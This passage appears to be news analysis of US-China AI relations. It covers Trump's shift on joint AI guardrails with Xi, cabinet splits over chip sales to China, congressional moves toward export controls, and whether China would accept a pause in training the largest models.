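Trump changed his position on guardrails within two months. In September he said he was reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*. On 20 November he told reporters that the trouble with super intelligence was that "it may be too super", and announced joint guardrails with Xi. In between, KJZZ reported, technical failures shook the country and midterm voters from both parties showed that they opposed unlimited growth in data centres. These events may have changed his mind, or he may have wanted something to announce after a trip with few concrete results. He could change his position again just as quickly.

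Trump's cabinet is divided over China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent is more hawkish. Before the summit Bessent criticised Lutnick's department for not putting Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. Asked later about disagreements in the cabinet, he said everyone was committed to following Trump's instructions. Trump says he wants to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none. Bessent's position may help the dialogue in Washington, because critics will find it harder to call the talks soft when the man running them has also tightened the chip rules, but it probably makes him harder for Beijing to trust.

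Congress is likely to push for more controls. The Republican defeat in the midterms and the Nvidia affair strengthened critics of chip sales. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said that Trump's rush to reinstate Huang showed "the need for Congress to act". Republicans are investigating too. Before Huang resigned, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had asked to interview him (WSVN's *Jensen Huang built the company that powers AI*). If Congress wrote the November restrictions into law, Beijing would be furious. But it would have less to gain by using the safety talks as leverage, because Trump could not suspend the restrictions as easily as he suspended the Affiliates Rule.

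Xi has his own reason to avoid a rupture with Washington. The Communist Party holds a leadership congress in 2027, where observers expect him to win a fourth term, and he is still purging senior officials. Stable relations would leave him freer to deal with both.

That does not make him likely to accept a slowdown in AI. Trump said in September that China, like him, wanted to leave the technology where it was. Chinese officials mostly talk about promoting AI development, and the foreign ministry responded to the distillation accusations by calling for more cooperation on it. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, says the country's priority is using AI in industry, especially in factories. A pause in training the largest models might therefore disrupt China's plans less than those of OpenAI or Anthropic. But if American models were ahead when the pause began, China would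 have to stay behind until it ended.
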